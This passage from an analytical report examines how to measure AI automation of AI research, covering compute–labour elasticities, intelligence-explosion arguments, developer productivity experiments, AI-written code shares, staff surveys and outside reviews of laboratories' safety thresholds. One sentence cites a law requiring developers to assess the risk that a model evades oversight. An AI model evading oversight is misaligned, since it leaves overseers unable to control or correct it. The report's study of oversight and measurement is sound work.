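He also argues that published elasticities are a poor guide to an explosion. Economists usually estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but an explosion would increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. Elasticities also tend to be higher over long periods, because firms find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI systems might reorganise research in days. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show that the true value is close to 1.

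A more specific argument is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Whitfill concluded that in this case complementarity would not prevent an explosion, as long as research was productive enough at reducing the compute needed both for experiments and for running AI researchers.

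The argument fails if useful experiments must be close to the size of the largest models. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the number of possible frontier-scale experiments has fallen, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. This is evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because laboratories also hired many more researchers over that period.

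There is also evidence that small experiments miss important improvements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the performance gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents could replace human effort cheaply at small scale, but this doesn't show that they could replace large experiments.

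### What laboratory researchers think

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most said the main constraint would be the time that experiments take. They still expected progress to be 2 to 20 times faster, because AI could avoid subtle bugs, choose better experiments and do more work that needs little compute.

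If compute was 70 per cent of costs and labour increased 900-fold, a guess of a twofold speed-up implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.67, and a guess of a twentyfold speed-up implies about 1.2. The researchers' guesses are therefore consistent with compute and labour being either complements (σ below 1) or substitutes (σ above 1). The researchers were also a small group recruited through the interviewers' contacts, and they made these guesses in March 2024, before AI agents did much research.

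In Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team estimates that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. With compute at 70 per cent of costs, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.7 times if σ is 0.5, 5 times if σ is 1 and 6.3 times if σ is 2. The researcher's estimate therefore fits an elasticity of about 1, though it was offhand and can't settle the question.

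The magazine also points out that AI researchers run on the same chips as experiments, and concludes that a laboratory should use AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. This goes too far, because AI with ideas only as good as theirs would still save them time. In the earlier example, where an agent designs a $1,000 experiment for $10, giving up 1 per cent of the experiments would pay for AI to design the rest.

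### If the elasticity is exactly 1

If σ is 1, extra labour always helps, but compute's share of costs determines how much. Davidson thinks the returns to AI research would then be high enough for an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025) conclude the opposite in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

Their measure is the return to research, which is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software. For an explosion, it must be above 1. They estimate it by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, weighted by their shares of costs. With compute at about two-thirds of research spending, their growth rates imply:

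return to research = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

In a software explosion, labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed. Labour makes up only a third of research effort, so the effective return falls to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, were above 1, but they also fall below 1 when divided by three.

Ho and Whitfill call their data and model flawed, and their inputs leave out academic research that laboratories use. The calculation also holds the number of experiments fixed, so better algorithms that reduced the compute needed for each experiment would raise the effective return. The calculation still shows that an elasticity of 1 is not enough for an explosion when compute takes up most of the budget.

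### New data from 2026

There is still no better estimate of σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 results inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human research labour, but leaves limits on experimental compute to future work.

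Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a better AI model raises research effort. In their economic model, AI progress accelerates by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with AI after a 16-point rise in the index. That works out at about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect the effect of each point to grow.

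Their model links this effect to what laboratories spend on internal inference:

extra research effort per point = quality factor × internal inference's share of research spending

Cunningham and colleagues put the quality factor at 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, internal inference would have to make up at least half of research spending to meet the 15 per cent threshold. Even a 9 per cent effect would require roughly 30 to 60 per cent of research spending, and they think the actual share is low. So the fourfold productivity gain probably overstates the increase in total research effort, or the quality factor is too low.

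Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of its research compute in six months, which means the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. Such rapid growth is hard to explain by cheaper chips alone, but σ can't be estimated from it because the models also improved and OpenAI did not report how the number or pay of its researchers changed.

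An experiment would give a more reliable answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute, possibly using AI labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. If compute is 70 per cent of costs, doubling would speed up progress by 18 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 26 per cent if it is 2, and few managers could guess that precisely. With ten times the researchers, progress would be 1.4 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 2.7 times as fast if it is 2.

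## Tracking tasks, time and headcount inside AI laboratories

An AI laboratory's accounts can show how much it spends on compute and researchers, but not whether a person or an AI system designed its experiments. Measuring automation inside the laboratory also requires data on which tasks AI does, how much it helps, how researchers spend their hours, and how many researchers the laboratory still needs.

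### A task list for AI research

O*NET, the US government's task database, describes AI research too broadly to be useful here. Its closest occupation is "computer and information research scientist", for which it lists 15 tasks. One is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) proposes a list of over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service to customers reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also divided tasks more finely where they need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree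 about those tasks.

Each task has a rating for how far current AI systems automate it.

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
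| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Ratings of 2 and 3 correspond to augmentation, and a rating of 5 to automation. A rating of 4 could correspond to either, depending on whether the list divides the work finely enough to make approving the result a separate task.

Epoch AI's researchers chose the ratings themselves and call the method quite subjective. They hope an improved version could become a single measure tracked over time, but averaging the ratings would be a poor way to produce it. Ten tasks rated 3 have the same average as five rated 5 and five rated 1, yet AI has automated none in the first case and half in the second. The percentage of tasks rated 5, weighted by the hours people spent on them before AI, would be easier to interpret.

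The list of tasks will also need to change. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI agents may share results in other ways. If nobody needs memos any more and the list still includes writing them, that would be recorded as a task AI has failed to automate. Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which the list would miss.

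A laboratory could replace the subjective ratings with its own data. It could sort records of its staff's AI sessions by task, or ask researchers how much AI helps with each task.

### What staff report

Surveys are among the easiest measures to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on each type of task, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Large gains would suggest more automation, and comparing teams would show whether safety research benefits as much as other research.

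The answers can overstate or understate AI's effect. Staff may exaggerate the benefits of a new tool, or stop noticing them once they are used to it. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may no longer think of it as part of their job and so leave it out of their answers.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

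People may also answer a different question from the one on the form. Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours a week on her usual work, without AI's help, and two hours using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 42 hours by hand. All of this would have taken 80 hours without AI, so she could report a twofold speed-up. But if the dashboard is worth no more to the project than two hours of her usual work, AI hasn't made her week's work more valuable.

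METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to try to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median reported gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Laboratories should therefore ask about value, though the range shows that the wording of the question can considerably affect the result.

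Even the value estimates may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know its research on such errors, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 per cent of the people it contacted by email responded, so the sample may also contain too many AI enthusiasts. METR recommends that laboratories survey their managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools.

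### Comparing self-reports with experiments

METR's first randomised study shows how wrong people can be about their own productivity. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and the developers recorded how long each task took. They believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it.

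If Anthropic's employees overestimated their gains by the same proportion as the developers in METR's experiment, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no strong reason to expect the same proportion, because METR studied a few developers who used older AI tools and did different work. The experiment is better evidence that self-reports need checking than it is a guide to how much to correct them.

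METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

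AI appears to have become more helpful, but neither of the later estimates rules out zero effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

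A study can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back a few tasks. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it. If he submits only the nine, the measured saving is 5 per cent. The saving across all ten is about 20 per cent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation in METR's data. The average speed-up was 6 per cent, but it was 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The analysis can't show how much AI would have helped on tasks that developers never submitted.

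AI agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed task. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. A laboratory would face the same difficulty with its own staff, and would lose research time whenever it made them work without AI.

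### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Laboratories publish figures for AI-written code more readily than other measures of automation. Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. People probably typed less than the remaining 20 per cent, because some of those lines came from automatic tools and Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code. Google's figure is 50 per cent of new code, according to Chan and colleagues. The companies may count different things, so these figures don't show that Anthropic has automated more than Google.

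The share of code written by AI doesn't show who decided what to build or whether an experiment was worth running. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI does all of it instantly, they can at most double their output of the same kind of work. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as they did before 2025, so much of it must be longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody would have written by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were additional work rather than automation of someone's existing tasks.

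Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how much research such an increase in code represents. His model assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with code. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, the gain is:

researcher's gain = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.8

This elasticity is unknown, but changing it hardly affects the result.

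| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster, so producing eight times as much code must have taken a very large speed-up from AI. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in coding time and speed-up have nearly offsetting effects on the researcher's gain when code output rises about eightfold, but they would not for every increase.

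Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI helps less with the most important code, the gain drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the gain drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. The 1.83 figure is a rough estimate from METR's first experiment. The model assumes researchers divide their time in the way that most benefits the research, but they may generate code because it is fun. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

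Research also depends on compute, so a laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa uses a formula in which the laboratory's pace is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.55. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive, research becomes only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress, but by this formula each researcher could still have become much more productive.

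Outsiders can study some laboratory code directly. Epoch AI examined changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor produced an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more. This method doesn't rely on counting lines of code, but the estimates come from AI models and cover only one software product. They leave out the experiments used to develop new models.

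### How researchers spend their time

Time records could capture work that code counts miss. Chan and colleagues propose software that recognises what researchers are doing on their screens and records how long they spend on each activity. The activities include doing research directly, such as designing experiments, writing code and analysing results, and managing AI, such as instructing an agent or reviewing its output. A shift from doing research directly to managing AI would be strong evidence of automation.

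Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code, 4 reviewing it and 16 on other work, and now spends 2 hours writing, 18 reviewing and 20 on other work. AI has taken over most of the writing, although she works as many hours as before. The records would also show a new bottleneck in human code review, which Anthropic reports has emerged as the volume of code has grown.

A fall in coding time alone would be ambiguous, because the researcher might have joined a team that does less coding or the company might have changed its priorities. Coding time can even rise because AI makes coding more productive, as in the last row of Kwa's table. Time records would therefore help to identify the elasticity as well as show which tasks AI has taken over.

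The software would miss some of the most important work, such as thinking about a problem on the way home. It also can't measure whether an hour of reviewing AI's output is more demanding than an hour of writing code. If AI takes over a task and nobody supervises it, the task disappears from the time records, and no time is recorded as AI use either. Laboratories would need to combine time records with a task list to notice this. Chan and colleagues rate the measure as moderately feasible, partly because employees may object to the monitoring.

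### Headcount, pay and the last human task

An AI laboratory's personnel records already show how many researchers it employs and what it pays them. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting headcount by team and seniority, excluding product developers, salespeople and other staff who don't do research. A falling headcount could mean that fewer people can do the same research with AI's help. A widening performance gap between researchers, for which pay is one possible proxy, could mean that AI greatly helps those who use it best.

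Both can change for other reasons. Funding may run out, or the laboratory may drop a line of research. A bidding war for a few famous researchers would widen the pay gap even if AI helped everyone equally.

Headcount and pay can also rise because of automation. Chan and colleagues cite *O-Ring Automation*, a 2026 paper by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, to support the point that human labour should become more valuable before full automation. O-ring models are named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They multiply together the quality of each task, so one task done badly can ruin the whole product.

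Suppose a research project is worth $1 million if all four of its tasks go right, and nothing otherwise. A researcher has 40 hours to divide among the tasks that AI can't do, and does each one better with more time. AI gets 90 per cent of its tasks right.

| Tasks AI does | Researcher's hours per task | Chance that the researcher gets each task right | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
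| 0 | 10 | 80% | 41% |
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 55% |
| 2 | 20 | 90% | 66% |
| 3 | 40 | 95% | 69% |
| 4 | – | – | 66% |

While AI does three tasks or fewer, the project is worthless without the researcher. As AI takes over more tasks, her 40 hours produce a more valuable project, so the laboratory has good reason to start more projects, hire more people and pay them more. Once AI can do the last task, the project has a 66 per cent chance of success without her. Employing her raises that chance by less than 4 percentage points, which is worth about $36,000, so her pay could fall sharply.

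Headcount can hold steady and pay can rise whether AI has automated little of the work or all of it except one essential task. A task list is little better for anticipating the final step. If AI has automated 59 of 60 tasks, automating the last one raises the share automated by less than 2 percentage points but could greatly speed up progress.

The last parts of AI research to be automated may be choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. A copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out compared the researcher's next step with one proposed by a model. It preferred the proposal from Claude Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice,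 it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are getting better at correcting mistakes, but at the time of the test they rarely improved on good human judgement.

### Incentives to misreport

Laboratories may overstate automation to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its code figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that some researchers may also play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

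Laboratories' safety policies create another incentive. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research, which is met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, found that neither had happened, because the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic both defines the threshold and decides whether it has been met, so outside checks are important.

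In its August risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold, according to SiliconANGLE. The measures of acceleration lag behind events, and the models had already passed the highest human scores on many of its automated research tests. Anthropic has also built CoBench, a test in which a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion about automated research for the next model, Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

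### Outside checks

Independent reviewers can find errors that readers of a public report would miss. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer could change a result by more than 5 percentage points.

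METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey questions and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. This access allows a better check, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't see the evidence.

METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1, along with 212 benchmark scores and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It found the model especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success, but below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments. METR suspected that the model could not fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it. Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, and METR did not set out to check whether the company was following its own policy.

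Tests of released models can also understate how much of laboratory researchers' work AI can do, because the researchers may use more powerful models internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos.

A broader review by METR assesses AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic as a whole instead of a single model. METR published it on 5 November 2026, shortly before the company released Mythos 5.2, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026).

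### What laboratories have to disclose

Current AI laws require laboratories to disclose more about risk than about automation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used to train the models it covers. As Chan and colleagues describe them, neither law requires laboratories to publish how their researchers spend their time or how much of the researchers' work AI does.

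Laboratories' voluntary policies add some information, but their thresholds are hard to compare. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic measures acceleration by the pace of progress, so if both laboratories had equally useful AI, one could pass its threshold without the other doing so.

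Laboratories can also withhold their most useful measurements. Anthropic removed many of its indicators of research acceleration from the public version of its August risk report because it considers them sensitive. If the company goes public, it will have to report its total number of employees, but that figure will combine researchers with all other staff.
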